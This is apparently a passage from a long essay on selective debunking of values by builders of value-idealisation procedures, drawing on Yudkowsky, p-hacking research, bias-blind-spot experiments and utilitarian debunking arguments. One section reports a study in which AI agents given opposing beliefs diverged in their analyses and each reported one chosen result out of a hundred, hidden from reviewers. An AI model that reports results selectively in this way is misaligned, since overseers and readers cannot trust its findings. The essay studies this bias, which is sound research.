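- If his hatred were weaker, he would give up the plan and feel horrified at his earlier self.

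Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The third finding is the causal part of a debunking argument. The fourth looks like confirmation because the improved Fred agrees with the verdict.

A builder could instead reduce compassion. Omar would then stop giving away a third of his salary and might look back on the gifts as a waste of money. With less grief, Ruth might stop driving to the cemetery. When an emotion that supports a value fades, the value usually fades too, and someone who no longer feels the emotion will tend to approve of the change. The fourth finding therefore shows what Fred's hatred was supporting, but a builder could produce the same kind of finding against almost any value that depends on feeling.

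The case against the murder must rest on Fred's own rejection of hatred, so a fair comparison is with someone who rejects compassion. Suppose Ned is hiding a young deserter in his barn. Ned says he is doing it because the army treats conscripts unjustly, but his real reason is that he pities the boy. He believes pity is never an appropriate reason to break the law, and he hopes to become a man who is not moved by it. If he felt less pity, he would hand the boy over and be ashamed of having hidden him. If the builder drops Fred's wish because of the four findings alone, the builder must drop Ned's too.

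Many people would hesitate over Ned. They might ask where he got his ideal of hardness, and whether his father beat it into him. That is a reasonable question, but Yudkowsky never asks it about Fred's ideal, which came with a myth about celestial beings. He traces Fred's wish to kill back to the hatred behind it, but he projects the ideal forward to see whether it lasts. If he had also traced the ideal back, he might have found a false belief in its history, and if he had also projected the hatred forward, he might have found that it deepened over the years.

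The difference in treatment is easy to miss because the murder is obviously wrong. Yudkowsky remarks that he would not murder Steve for Fred in any case. His objection is to what Fred wants, and would hold even if Fred had never wished to be free of hatred.

### Compassion without hatred

Yudkowsky objects elsewhere to a builder deciding in advance which emotions are good. If someone biases the procedure by extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred, he asks where that person got the idea that compassion is good and hatred is not. It came from a human judgement, and the procedure already takes account of such judgements through people's wish to be better. He would therefore let that wish determine which of their emotions count as good. Similarly, he thinks programmers who write in their own standard of wisdom and use it to pick leaders would be taking over the world by proxy.

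Requiring the builder to follow Ned's wish, rather than a fixed list of good emotions, removes one kind of discretion. The builder could apply the list without knowing anything about Ned, but can get his wish wrong, and someone else can check. The wish can also go against the builder's taste, as it does if Ned really wants to be hard-hearted.

But people can have conflicting wishes about what kind of person to be. When Ruth is on the motorway at night, she wishes she could let the grave go, but when she is standing beside it, she wishes she came every month. Omar wishes he could buy a winter coat without feeling guilty, and he also wishes he gave away half his salary. A builder who prefers Omar's values can use only Ruth's wish on the motorway and Omar's wish to give more, and still report both accurately.

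The builder could follow the stronger wish, the older one, or the one that would survive more thought. These rules can conflict, so the builder must also choose between them. The order of the questions matters too. Fred wishes he were free of hatred, but while he is angry he may also wish he were less squeamish about killing. If the procedure starts with the wish to be free of hatred, it removes the hatred, and Fred no longer has a reason to want to be less squeamish. If it starts with the angry wish, it may remove his scruples first. Yudkowsky would allow a procedure to try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no coherent answer.

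He acknowledges that the programmers keep some power: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." They choose the starting point, and he allows that different starting points might settle into different final definitions of what people want.

His answer therefore moves much of the builder's discretion from choosing emotions to choosing which of the subject's wishes to consult. The builder has little left to choose when those wishes agree, but may have as much freedom as before when they conflict. Such conflicts arise when people who hold demanding values wish on some days that they didn't, as they often do.

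### Measuring reruns in bits

A builder who dislikes a result can change the procedure and run it again. Yudkowsky considers the case where most of humanity turns out not to care about being nice. The programmers may then shut the system down and try another design, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human, or the same human with an initial push towards altruism. But he calls it gerrymandering if they search through acceptable designs for one that suits them especially well.

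He would allow at least three tries, and says three tries amount to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A bit is the amount of choice in picking one of two options, and picking one of *n* options gives log₂(*n*) bits, so three tries give log₂(3), or about 1.6. Sixteen tries give 4 bits, and he thinks a builder should be extremely reluctant to make that many.

If every design has the same chance of producing a given result, a builder who tries *n* designs can make that result at most *n* times as likely as a builder who tries one. Suppose each design has an independent 10% chance of discarding Ruth's duties and keeping Omar's concern for strangers. The chance that at least one design does this is 27% with three tries and 81% with sixteen.

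Yudkowsky counts whole attempts, but a builder can exercise the same influence through small design choices that nobody declares. Consider five of them:

- Does childhood end at twelve or at eighteen?
- Does a strong emotion count if it has since faded?
- Is one witness enough to establish an origin?
- Does an unknown origin count against a value?
- Must the subject have written evidence of adult reflection to earn an exemption?

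Each of the five questions has two answers, which gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of the procedure (5 bits), twice the sixteen that worried Yudkowsky. A builder who works out how each answer would affect Ruth and then announces a single official run has had more choice than one who openly makes sixteen attempts.

Five bits is an upper limit, because many of the 32 versions may give identical verdicts, and a builder who cares only about whether Ruth keeps one value is choosing between two outcomes at most. The builder might also have settled all five questions by tossing a coin, in which case nobody used the options to favour anyone.

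Yudkowsky thinks some searching is legitimate. The builder may look for a procedure whose answer is coherent, provided that the search is small, stops at the first acceptable version, and does not force people's wishes to agree. Someone he calls a Last Judge should then check that the answer makes sense. Most importantly, the builder must look only for coherence. Rerunning the procedure because people's wishes were a muddle may meet this condition, but rerunning it because Ruth kept her duties to the dead does not.

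### Undisclosed choices in research

Scientists have studied the same problem in their own work. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reported an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their birth dates, and the difference was statistically significant.

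Everything in the report was true, but it left out that 34 students had taken part, that some had heard a third song, and that the researchers had asked ten other questions. They had checked the results after roughly every ten students, with no fixed stopping point. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was no longer significant.

Simmons and colleagues then simulated experiments with no real effect, where a properly run test would find one only 5% of the time. They let the simulated researcher make four kinds of choice. Choosing between two outcome measures raised the false-positive rate to 9.5%, and adding participants after a disappointing result raised it to 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to account for gender raised it to 11.7%, and being free to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. All four together raised it to 60.7%. As with the builder's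 stages, someone who looked at each choice separately would badly underestimate their combined effect.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn blame selective analysis on ambiguity and the desire for a result, and do not think malice is needed. In about 30 published articles, they found researchers discarding reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these limits was clearly wrong, so a researcher could justify whichever one gave the desired result. The builder could similarly justify ending childhood at either twelve or eighteen. Looking back in 2018, they recalled that everyone knew such practices were wrong, but thought them wrong "the way it is wrong to jaywalk".

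A builder who ran the procedure once and never tried an alternative may still have been selective. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*, using an imagined study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. If the predicted pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher may perform just one reasonable analysis, but would have performed a different one if the data had come out differently.

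Gelman and Loken write the result of a test planned in advance as *T*(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data and φ stands for the choices about how to analyse it. If the researcher makes those choices after seeing the data, the result becomes *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). Similarly, if *c* stands for the builder's choices about searching, evidence and exemptions, the verdict on a value *a* should be *v*(*a*; *c*), with the same *c* for every value. If the builder adjusts the choices to suit the value, the verdict becomes *v*(*a*; *c*(*a*)). This can happen without rerunning the procedure, and the builder may sincerely believe that each choice was the obvious one.

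Gelman and Loken point out that the logic of significance testing depends on what researchers would have done with other data, though they concede that criticising researchers on this basis might seem unfair. An accusation of selective debunking similarly concerns what the builder would have done if the same history had belonged to a value they liked.

Builders who use a language model to judge where values came from have further choices to make. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that researchers who use a model to label data can change the labels by how they configure it, and that this risk adds to the usual freedom in analysing the labels. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can also easily run a released model, inspect the output and revise the analysis as often as they like.

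AI systems also let researchers watch the choices accumulate. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, without telling any of them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report.

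The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them grew as they went on, and widened again when they chose what to report. On immigration, the final gap in the estimated effect was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views in a study where 42 teams analysed the same survey data.

The agents' notes contain a close parallel to the builder's treatment of Ruth and Omar. Two agents with opposing beliefs each ran a simple analysis and found a small negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs took this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The agent with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and adjusted for them.

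An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses, with no significant difference between the two sides. When human experts reviewed 40 of them, a majority of the reviewers passed 31. The reviewers saw a summary of the one analysis each agent reported, but not the other 99.

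## Do people and language models debunk opposing values more readily?

The builder removed rejected values 2.2 times as often as favoured ones, but that figure came from invented probabilities, whereas experiments can show how people behave. The classic experiments test two habits that would make a builder selective. People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, and they examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. These experiments don't ask anyone to idealise a person's values, or to decide whether a value's history discredits it.

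### The bias blind spot

People tend to think that common biases affect others more than themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure. On a nine-point scale, the students' average rating was 5.31 for their own susceptibility and 6.75 for the average American's.

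Stanford students might have good reason to think they reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap between how biased they rated themselves and their classmates was smaller (5.05 against 5.85), and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport also rated themselves as less biased than the other people travelling that day.

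The students did think themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people admit to these failings because they notice them, at the time or when the deadline passes. The airport survey fits this explanation, but most of the biases that people rarely notice were also the ones that reflect badly on them, so embarrassment may explain part of the gap.

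If noticing mistakes matters, a builder is badly placed to do it. Someone who underestimates how long a task will take discovers the mistake when the deadline arrives, but if a builder wrongly discards Ruth's duties to the dead, the mistake never becomes obvious, because nobody knows the correct result.

These samples were small, but the main finding has held up. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) registered their plans in advance and repeated the work with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. They estimated the gap for biases at 1.00 standard deviation, which is large. They also found a smaller gap (0.34) for procrastination and the other familiar failings, which the original study had not. People may therefore still flatter themselves about faults they notice, but less than they do about biases.

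Pronin, Lin and Ross also told people about a bias just after they had shown it. They asked 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Of the 79, only 24% accepted that they would score lower on an objective measure, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of the 79 surely were better than average, but far too many rated themselves that way for all of them to be right.

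In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence. The experimenter gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low one, regardless of their answers. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score had a higher opinion of the test. When the researchers described this bias to them, the students in those pairs thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own score had influenced their own opinion (3.57).

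Nearly all of this difference came from the high scorers. They rated their partner's bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67, whereas the low scorers rated the two almost equally. It seems easier to see bias in someone who rejects a test than in someone who praises it. If the same is true of debunking criteria, Ruth will look self-protective when she complains that the criteria are bad, but Omar won't when he approves of criteria that happen to spare him.

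Pronin and her colleagues begin their paper with an observation even closer to the builder's case. They write that people may concede that their experience or group identity shaped their views, but feel that in their own case it gave them insight. This would be an exemption in the sense used here, like saying that Ruth's upbringing distorted her view of the dead but Omar's gave him insight about strangers. The three studies don't test this idea, since they cover susceptibility to biases and not the history of people's moral views.

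### Looking inward and looking at behaviour

Pronin's explanation for the blind spot is that people check themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts and motives, but judge whether others are biased from their behaviour. Most biases operate without our noticing, so looking inward doesn't reveal them.

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Kugler tested whether the gap would close if observers could hear what people were thinking. Pronin describes the experiments in her chapter of Zanna's *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009). Every test-taker learned that they had done badly on the social intelligence test. They thought aloud about how good the test was, rated it, and then judged whether their score had biased that rating. Observers saw the score and the rating, and half of them also heard the recorded thoughts.

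Observers saw more bias in the test-takers than the test-takers saw in themselves, and hearing the test-takers' thoughts made no difference. The more harshly a test-taker had rated the test, the more bias observers saw (a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Test-takers' judgements of their own bias were only weakly related to how harshly they had rated the test (0.17, not statistically significant). A second experiment, on people who rated their own traits as better than average, showed the same pattern.

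Disbelief in the recordings probably doesn't explain the results. The observers had some reason for suspicion, since only 3 of the 27 test-takers said anything to suggest they might be biased. But most of a fresh group of observers thought the recordings were genuine, and the results stayed the same when the researchers left out the doubtful ones.

The observers had a point, because a sincere account of someone's thoughts is poor evidence that they are free of a bias that works unnoticed. The builder can therefore reasonably decline to take Ruth's word that she thought hard about the dead during her drives to the cemetery, but Omar's word is no better as evidence. A builder who shares Omar's view, however, may think through Omar's reasons as if they were their own, find them convincing, and so give his thoughts the trust that people usually reserve for their own. Pronin and Kugler did not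 test this, because they did not compare observers who shared the test-takers' views with observers who rejected them.

People may even define bias differently for themselves than for others. In one study, students chose between two definitions of being biased at roulette after a run of four reds. One was about thoughts (believing that black must be due) and the other about behaviour (placing an unusually large bet on black). Students who imagined themselves at the table chose the definition about thoughts 68% of the time, compared with 42% for those who imagined a woman called Linda there. Someone who judged themselves by their thoughts and Linda by her behaviour could place the same bet as her and count only her as biased.

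Pronin's chapter also describes a study in which students in California voted on proposals that the researchers had randomly linked to the Democrats or the Republicans. The party labels strongly influenced the votes, but the voters thought the influence was smaller than observers did. Voters who had consciously thought about their party's position were more willing to admit that it had swayed them. A builder who never thinks "I disagree with Ruth about this" may similarly conclude that the disagreement had no effect.

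Feelings can also be a sign of bias, but people may misread them. In another study, students read about a plan to deduct 20% from the university application scores of people from the northeastern United States. The experimenters printed the materials on purple paper and told some students that the colour had been irritating people. Northeastern students who heard this rated themselves as less biased about the plan than those who did not, apparently because they blamed the paper for their annoyance. The effect was only just statistically significant. Still, a builder who feels irritated while reading about Ruth's cemetery visits has a reason to check the verdict, but may not do so if they blame the irritation on a long day.

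It is unclear how much teaching people about bias helps. Pronin and Kugler had students read an article about how little introspection reveals, and the students then showed no blind spot when they compared themselves with their classmates. But in *I AM Being Fair*, a set of studies on interpersonal conflict, participants let their liking for someone sway their judgement, even after the researchers had explained the bias and asked them to correct for it. The article changed what students said about themselves, but a builder would have to remove a bias from a judgement, which is what *I AM Being Fair* tested.

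### Is the blind spot a real mistake?

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested three explanations for the blind spot in two experiments with 653 and 404 adults in Canada and the United States. They found the blind spot in both experiments, but its size (0.45 and 0.40 standard deviations) was less than half what Chandrashekar and colleagues reported.

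People with higher scores on a short intelligence test had slightly larger blind spots, meaning a stronger tendency to think themselves less biased than others (a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments). So did people who said they valued evidence against their own beliefs. The second experiment also measured six biases directly. For five of them, people who thought themselves less susceptible than others were no less susceptible. The more intelligent participants were less prone to three of the six, but this did not explain their larger blind spots. A builder's intelligence is therefore a poor reason to trust their claim to be fair.

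Pronin's explanation did only a little better. She and Kugler had found that people relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. Participants in the 2022 study said they relied more on behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. How much they favoured introspection for themselves accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. This makes introspection less likely to be the main cause, but it does not undermine the experiment with the recordings, which measured what people's judgements tracked and did not depend only on what they said about their methods.

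Mandel and colleagues favour a third explanation, which is that the blind spot comes largely from how researchers ask the question. Participants first read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people. They repeat this when they rate the average respondent, but it gives them much less information about themselves. As this account predicts, 74% of participants in the first experiment rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, while only 50% rated themselves there. Self-ratings also varied more. If this explanation is right, the blind spot may have little effect outside the laboratory.

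Even so, the ratings cannot all be accurate, because respondents cannot, on average, be less biased than the average respondent. People either underestimate their own bias or overestimate everyone else's. The gap alone doesn't show which, just as the parole study could not show whether the hungry judges or the well-fed ones were mistaken.

*Everyone I don't like is biased* (2026) is a newer study that bears more directly on Ruth and Omar, and its result is harder to explain by the wording of the question. In the first of its three experiments, people compared themselves with others they knew personally. They thought themselves considerably less biased than someone they disliked, but no less biased than someone they liked. They knew both people, so a general statement about human bias should have applied equally to both.

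The participants in the other two experiments were Democrats and Republicans, who judged themselves somewhat less biased than members of their own party and much less biased than their opponents. In all three experiments, how participants felt about the other person statistically explained the differences. This does not show that those feelings caused the judgments of bias, since people may also come to dislike those they consider biased.

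If unfair treatment comes from dislike, a builder who enjoys Ruth's company may treat her more fairly than their disagreement would suggest. But *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) traces the perception of bias partly to disagreement itself. When people see that others judge matters differently, they infer that something must be distorting the others' judgement. On that account, the builder could be fond of Ruth and still look for a bias behind her belief.

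*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) opens with a survey of 951 visitors to a website about morality, who rated how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Each side thought the other was substantially more biased. They cannot both be right about which party is worse. But calling someone biased is only the start of a debunking argument, and the bias blind spot gives both sides some reason to hesitate before dismissing their opponents as biased.

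### Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

A builder also has to weigh evidence about where values came from. In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) review many ways people protect what they already believe. They cite Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) on biased evaluation of evidence, and Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) on "motivated skepticism", or discrediting information because it conflicts with one's beliefs.

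Experiments on partisan bias often give people information that is identical except for whether it supports or challenges their side, then test whether they rate it more highly when it supports them. "At Least Bias Is Bipartisan", by Ditto and colleagues, pools experiments of this kind and reports similar levels of bias in liberals and conservatives. If both sides do it, choosing builders from one political camp would offer no protection against it.

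Several of the habits that Oeberst and Imhoff list correspond to stages of an idealisation procedure. People seek out information that fits their beliefs, as when a builder keeps interviewing Ruth's relatives. They apply different standards to welcome and unwelcome information, as when a builder accepts a remark from Ruth's brother but questions a similar one from Omar's sister. They also preserve a belief by classing cases that don't fit as exceptions. A builder who believes that upbringing distorts moral views could do this by treating Omar's church as unusually enlightened.

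Oeberst and Imhoff argue that none of this requires a motive. People favour information that fits a hypothesis even when they have no stake in whether it is true and are trying to be unbiased. Oeberst and Imhoff cite evidence from scientific research, forensic investigation and the courts, where people are supposed to be impartial. They propose that belief alone could explain a whole range of biases, though they accept that motives may add to the effect. A builder with nothing to gain from the verdict on Ruth could therefore still search unevenly, just from expecting her value to have a bad origin.

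There is a serious objection to calling all this bias. Someone with good grounds for a belief should be more suspicious of evidence against it. Suppose a woman is 90% confident that a job-training scheme works. She thinks that 80% of studies are sound and report the truth, while the other 20% are so badly done that their results are a coin toss. Two studies of the scheme use the same methods, and she reads one of them:

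- If it reports that the scheme works, the probability that it is sound is (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72 / 0.82, or about 88%.
- If it reports that the scheme fails, the probability is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 44%.

Someone who is 90% confident that a scheme works can rate a study supporting it twice as highly as an opposing study with identical methods, without making any mistake in reasoning. Someone who is 90% confident that the scheme fails would reverse the ratings. An experiment that finds only this difference therefore doesn't show whether people are biased or are using their prior beliefs reasonably. Researchers would also need to know whether people's initial confidence was justified, or whether they adjusted their ratings by more than that confidence warranted.

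The same objection applies to some of the blind-spot studies. A student whose friends have always praised her tact has some reason to doubt a social intelligence test that ranks her in the bottom third.

A builder might try to use this defence. Suppose the builder is 90% confident that nobody owes the dead anything, and thinks that 80% of upbringings teach a duty only if it is real, while the other 20% teach duties by coin toss. On learning that Ruth's upbringing taught her duties to the dead, the builder should conclude, by the same arithmetic, that hers was probably a coin-toss upbringing (56%). The builder seems to have found a debunking argument.

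But on these assumptions, the builder should also have become more confident that Ruth is right. An upbringing would have a 90% chance of teaching her this duty if it is real and a 10% chance if it is imaginary, so learning that hers taught it raises the probability that the duty is real from 10% to 50%. The builder distrusts her upbringing only because the builder doubts her value, so that distrust cannot count as further evidence against the value. To debunk the value, the builder needs a reason to distrust her upbringing that does not depend on her being wrong about the dead.

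Prior beliefs can therefore excuse a reader who doubts a surprising study, but they are a much weaker excuse for a builder who wants to discard a value because of its origin.

### When people think bias is right

A builder who noticed the unevenness might not want to correct it. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021), in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, review experiments showing that people sometimes think others ought to believe what is kind or loyal, even when the evidence points the other way.

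In one experiment, participants read about a newly married man whose evidence suggested a 70% chance of divorce. Most agreed that his evidence showed this, but also thought he was obliged to stay optimistic. They judged him more justified in believing he had no chance of divorcing than in believing the 70% figure. In another case, they said that someone whose spouse was probably dying should believe recovery was more likely than the doctor's report suggested, and they said so more strongly if they thought optimism would help the patient.

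People endorse bias in some situations but not others. Participants thought that someone deciding whether to open a small business should judge the odds accurately, but that someone who had already opened one should be overconfident, because confidence would help them persevere. They also approved of giving friends the benefit of the doubt and of refusing to judge individuals by statistics about their group.

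A builder with these attitudes may find it indecent to ask whether Omar's concern for starving children is just a product of his church. The builder might not ask, out of respect for a good man, and would not see this as a mistake. The same feeling could protect Ruth, since many people would hesitate to cross-examine a grieving daughter about her mother. Whether Omar or Ruth is spared the question depends on which value the builder thinks it would be wrong to doubt.

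In the case of the newly married man, participants also agreed more strongly that he had sufficient evidence when he held the optimistic belief than when he held the one that matched his evidence. Moral approval seems to have affected how they judged the evidence. If this happens to a builder, they will sincerely note that the evidence for the favoured value was adequate, and an auditor who reads the note will find no sign of special treatment.

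These experiments concern factual beliefs about divorce, illness and business, and people might apply stricter or looser standards to the origins of moral values. Cusimano and Lombrozo report that people who value open-minded thinking tend to hold more accurate beliefs and are less susceptible to some biases, which is a reason to choose them as builders. But people who scored high on a similar measure in the experiments by Mandel and colleagues had slightly larger blind spots, so open-minded builders' belief that they are being fair still needs checking.

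### Language models with assigned beliefs

A builder may not avoid these human habits by handing the judgement to a language model. The AI agents that Miao and colleagues studied interpreted the same result differently when the researchers gave them opposing beliefs. This resembles motivated scepticism, whether or not a language model has anything like a motive. If Oeberst and Imhoff are right that a belief is enough to produce this pattern in people, even without a motive, the resemblance is not very surprising.

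Those agents analysed survey data, and none had to judge whether a value's history discredits it. But the builder could easily reproduce the conditions by describing Omar's concern as a moral achievement and Ruth's duties as a custom. Those instructions would give the model a belief before it read either history.

Leaving out those descriptions would remove one source of unevenness, but the model could still have learned to favour one kind of value in training. The experiment does not measure this, because the researchers supplied the beliefs. AI developers look for such leanings with paired prompts from opposing political sides. A builder would need a comparison closer to the task, in which the model is given Ruth's history with Omar's value, and Omar's history with Ruth's value.

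## Have philosophers and economists who correct values spared their own?

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, some moral philosophers have published judgments about whether a value's history discredits it, both for values they reject and for values they share. We can check their work by asking what criterion they used, which values it removed, which values they kept, and whether the criterion also applies to the values they kept.

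Utilitarians are the clearest case. They believe that people should always do whatever produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally, which is close to Omar's outlook. Several of them have argued that evolution explains why people hold rival moral views, but not why anyone holds the utilitarian one.

### The footbridge and the switch

Their best-known example compares two cases. In the footbridge case, most people refuse to push a very large stranger in front of the runaway trolley. In the other, most people say you should pull a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Either act kills one person and saves five.

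Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies both answers. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger is wrong because it uses him merely as a means. But in another version of the case, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits the large stranger, who is lying on the loop. Pulling the switch then uses him as a means too, and most people still approve of it.

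In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer argues that there is no point in looking for such a principle, because science can explain the two reactions without one. He relies on brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" violations, such as pushing someone to his death. The minority who approved of such acts when they reduced overall harm took longer to answer, as Greene had predicted, and showed more activity in areas associated with reasoning.

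Singer traces the emotional reaction to evolution. Our ancestors lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling or clubbing, so we have inherited strong and immediate reactions to such violence. Killing by railway switch has been possible for only a century or two, too short a time to affect inherited emotions. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing existed a million years ago. He calls the scans preliminary and says they cannot prove any moral view without further argument.

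The argument removes the intuition against pushing the stranger. It also threatens many objections to utilitarianism, because critics often rely on similar intuitions, such as that a sheriff must not frame an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching several others. Singer keeps the judgement that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He accepts that this may also be an intuition, but calls it a rational one and doubts that evolution produced it. He compares it to an axiom of the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view [...] of the Universe".

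In *Fresh Air?*, Tersman (2007) finds a gap in the argument against the footbridge intuition. Even if the age of a way of killing has no moral importance, some other difference between the cases might. Tersman thinks Singer has confused explaining why someone holds a belief with explaining why the belief is true. For example, a teacher's influence may explain why someone believes that the earth is round, but it doesn't explain why the earth is round.

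Tersman offers a better version. If evolution would have given people this reaction whether or not pushing is worse, the reaction is poor evidence that pushing is worse. He compares this case with the trial for the murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. Palme's widow picked a man out of a line-up, but she had already heard that the suspect was an alcoholic, and the other men in the line-up were police officers. The appeal court acquitted the man because what she had heard could explain her choice even if he was innocent.

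Singer's exemption for "rational" intuitions is harder to defend. He takes the slower answers as a sign that reason overcame emotion, and says that approving of the push is "surely, the rational answer". But people can also reason their way to the opposite answer. Someone who follows Kant might think for a week about what it means to use a person merely as a means, and still refuse to push.

Singer, following the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, says that everyday moral reasoning is usually rationalisation. If that is enough to dismiss the Kantian's week of thought, it may also be enough to dismiss the other group's few extra moments. To justify treating them differently, Kahane says, the debunker would have to show that the discredited intuitions really caused the Kantian's belief in Kant's principle. That takes evidence about Kantians, and it is only fair to look for the same kind of evidence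 about utilitarians.

### Family, self and strangers

De Lazari-Radek and Singer applied the evolution criterion more widely in 2012, in an argument that Cosker-Rowland sets out in detail. They used it against the belief that people have stronger reason to help their own children, and also against the belief that people have stronger reason to pursue their own interests, because ancestors who held this second belief would have been less likely to sacrifice themselves for strangers. The argument therefore counts against both family loyalty and egoism, the theory that each person should pursue their own good.

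They keep Sidgwick's axiom because they think natural selection would at most make people treat strangers well in order to trade with them or avoid revenge. They also consider the theory that selection can favour traits that benefit a whole group, which looks more favourable to kindness. Its defenders, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, still expect such selection to produce "within-group niceness and between-group nastiness".

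If this is right, impartial concern and family loyalty have different origins, and a debunker may treat them differently. Cosker-Rowland does not claim to know whether it is right, but points out that the main critics are willing to grant it. They argue that the criterion applies to impartial concern anyway.

### Does the criterion reach impartial concern?

Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* supports Kahane's objection that impartial concern merely extends an evolved concern for family. Vavova uses Greene's own phrase, "garbage in, garbage out", against him, arguing that if evolution has corrupted our most basic moral intuitions, careful reasoning from them will produce corrupted conclusions.

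Vavova also doubts that the evolutionary story adds anything. Many people already suspect, without any help from biology, that killing by pulling a lever is no better than killing by pushing, and that it makes no moral difference whether a child is drowning in front of us or starving far away. Where people already see no good reason for a distinction, evolution gives them little further reason to drop it. Where they have no other doubts, the evolutionary story would have to be reason enough by itself, and then it undermines impartial concern too. A builder who simply thinks that partiality is unfair should say so, without appealing to how Ruth's values evolved.

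Whether impartial concern is an extension of family concern depends on how a person came to it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer exempt people who find Sidgwick's axiom self-evident after reflection and do not derive it from another intuition. Cosker-Rowland supports judging beliefs by their history in this way, with an example from Vavova. Blake takes part in an experiment and comes to believe that virtual-reality therapy works for anxiety. She then learns that half the participants saw a video that primed them to misread the data, and she cannot find out whether she was one of them. Blake should no longer trust her belief, but Alice, who never took part and has read all the evidence, may go on believing the same thing. Similarly, two people may both accept Sidgwick's axiom when only one of them deserves the exemption.

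Singer has more trouble with the influence of Christianity, because he raised it himself. He suggests that people may hold their views on abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for nearly 2,000 years. Even people who have given up the religion may keep moral intuitions they got from their parents and teachers.

Tersman applies this to Sidgwick's axiom. He remarks that many Christians will like the axiom if we replace "Universe" with "God". Early Christians taught that love should extend beyond family, tribe and even the Christian community. Tersman quotes Cyprian, a third-century bishop, who praised people for doing good to everyone, not only to fellow believers. He also cites Rodney Stark's argument that this message helped Christianity spread through the mixed population of the Roman Empire.

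Tersman goes too far in calling this teaching entirely new, since Stoic philosophers had already described all human beings as members of one community. But he needs only the weaker claim that a Christian culture encouraged people to find the axiom obvious, which seems at least as likely as Singer's suggestion about euthanasia.

Singer uses a Christian upbringing to cast doubt on traditional views about suicide and euthanasia, but when he defends the axiom, he asks only whether evolution explains it. This is the clearest sign of uneven application in his article. He might have a good answer; for example, he could try to show that people in cultures with no Christian influence accept the axiom just as readily. But he would need to give that answer, and people with traditional views about euthanasia could try to give a similar one.

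Kahane thinks evolution explains the belief that pain is bad as well as it explains any belief. But utilitarians need this belief or something like it, because the instruction to maximise well-being gives no practical guidance until someone specifies what well-being is. In a later paper, Kahane lists some accounts of the good life that evolution would not explain, such as ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths or celibate communion with God. A utilitarian could adopt one of these, but the resulting theory would be nothing like the one Singer set out to defend.

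Philosophers other than utilitarians have also spared their own values. Kahane gives the example of Roger Crisp, who proposed that people check the origins of their intuitions. Crisp suggests that we value accomplishment apart from the pleasure it brings only because early societies that valued it did better than others. But he thinks the intuition that it is rational to pursue one's own interests passes his tests better than any other. Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter point out that evolution favours animals that care more about themselves, so it would have encouraged this intuition whether or not it is true. If valuing accomplishment is suspect because it helped people survive, it is hard to see why the intuition about self-interest is not suspect for the same reason.

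### Can anyone debunk without hitting their own view?

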